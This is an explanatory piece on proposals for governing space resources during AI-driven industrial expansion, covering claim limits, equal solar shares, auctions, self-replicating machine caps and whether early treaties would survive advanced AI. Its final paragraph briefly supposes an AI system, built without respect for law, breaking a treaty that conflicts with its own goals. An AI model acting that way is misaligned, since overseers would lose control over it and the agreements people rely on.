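| Proposal | Cause of competition it addresses | Who would enforce it | What happens if one party outgrows the enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary limits on claims | A short head start turns into permanent control | The leading space powers, through launch licences and export controls | The party can ignore the limits |
| Equal shares | People who own nothing cannot compete with rich owners of machines | Courts and a register that all space powers recognise | People keep their titles but may receive nothing |
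| Auctions | Rivals waste resources racing to arrive first | An international body that can collect payments and cancel rights | The party stops paying |
| Limits on self-replicating machines | One side gains strength so fast that the other considers attacking first | Inspectors, and the countries that supply chips | The limits fail, especially if the machines can make their own chips |

Temporary limits could be bans on using certain resources, a requirement for many countries' approval, or informal norms. They could start automatically, for instance when the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. The space economy is already about half a per cent of world output by broad counts, which include satellite television and navigation devices. Negotiators would therefore have to define which activities count towards the trigger, perhaps only mining and manufacturing in space.

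That trigger could leave little time to act. If Earth's economy stays the same size, an industry at 1 per cent of it needs 6.6 doublings to match it. This takes 6.6 years if the industry doubles annually, or about four years at the 7.6-month doubling time in Metzger and colleagues' model. Diplomacy can take longer. Forethought cites Intelsat, an international satellite project that started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent agreements after five years and took four more to bring them into force. In nine years of annual doubling, the space industry would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's economy to about five times its size.

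MacAskill also wants new laws to expire unless legislators renew them, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. A fixed term of 20 years would be too long if industry doubled annually, since it would grow a millionfold in that time. He suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work, which would bring the review forward if AI developed quickly.

If the Sun's output were divided equally among eight billion people, each would have a claim to about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 2,500 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. People who own no land or stock would gain an income by renting their claims to firms that could build collectors. The law might have to forbid permanent sales of these claims, as with the proposed "reservation" of land for people.

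The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a way to divide mineral sites fairly. A mining firm that applies for part of the deep seabed can be required to propose two areas of equal estimated value. An international authority then picks one to reserve, mainly for developing countries, and the firm gets the other. Since the firm does not know which area it will keep, it has reason to choose two equally good ones. The same method could work for asteroids. But the United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

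Auctions would give resources to the highest bidder instead of the first to arrive, and governments could share the proceeds. Selling early would bring in very little, though, because bidders would discount profits decades away. Short leases or a share of later profits would bring the public more. Since 2000, Congress has barred the FCC from auctioning orbits or spectrum for international satellite services.

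Limits on self-replicating machines would slow the growth that makes a preventive attack tempting. MacAskill suggests that countries could agree to cap the number of chips or power stations they build each year. Annual inspections might work in space if industry there doubled once a year, but an industry that doubled monthly could grow about 4,000-fold between inspections. A rule requiring space industries to import their chips would be easier to enforce, at least until the machines could make their own.

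### Would early rules survive advanced AI?

One view is that rules made before advanced AI will not last, because whoever gains the most from AI will be strong enough to ignore them. This is the commitment problem applied to treaties. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost sixty years, but that is weak evidence against this view, since nobody has yet been able to mine on a scale that would make breaking Article II worthwhile.

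MacAskill argues that countries have a reason to negotiate early, while nobody knows who will win. A guaranteed 80 per cent of a vast supply of resources is more attractive than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, because it has the same average value without the risk. A country that has already won no longer faces that risk, so it has much less reason to sign an agreement.

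An early agreement could also affect who becomes strong enough to break it. If the leading powers all left space resources alone for a time, none could use them to outgrow the rest. MacAskill thinks such an agreement could reduce the eventual size of a rapid industrial expansion by about a factor of a billion, because Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. He currently sees little serious negotiation, since most of the governments and companies involved apparently think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

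Advanced AI might make agreements harder to break. If the machines that mined asteroids and built collectors were designed to obey the law, a government or company could not simply order them to violate a treaty. But if the designers failed to make an AI system respect the law, this safeguard would not stop it from violating a treaty that conflicted with its own goals. MacAskill also believes that AI could make commitments permanent. This would lock in bad rules as firmly as good ones, which is one reason he wants new laws to expire.
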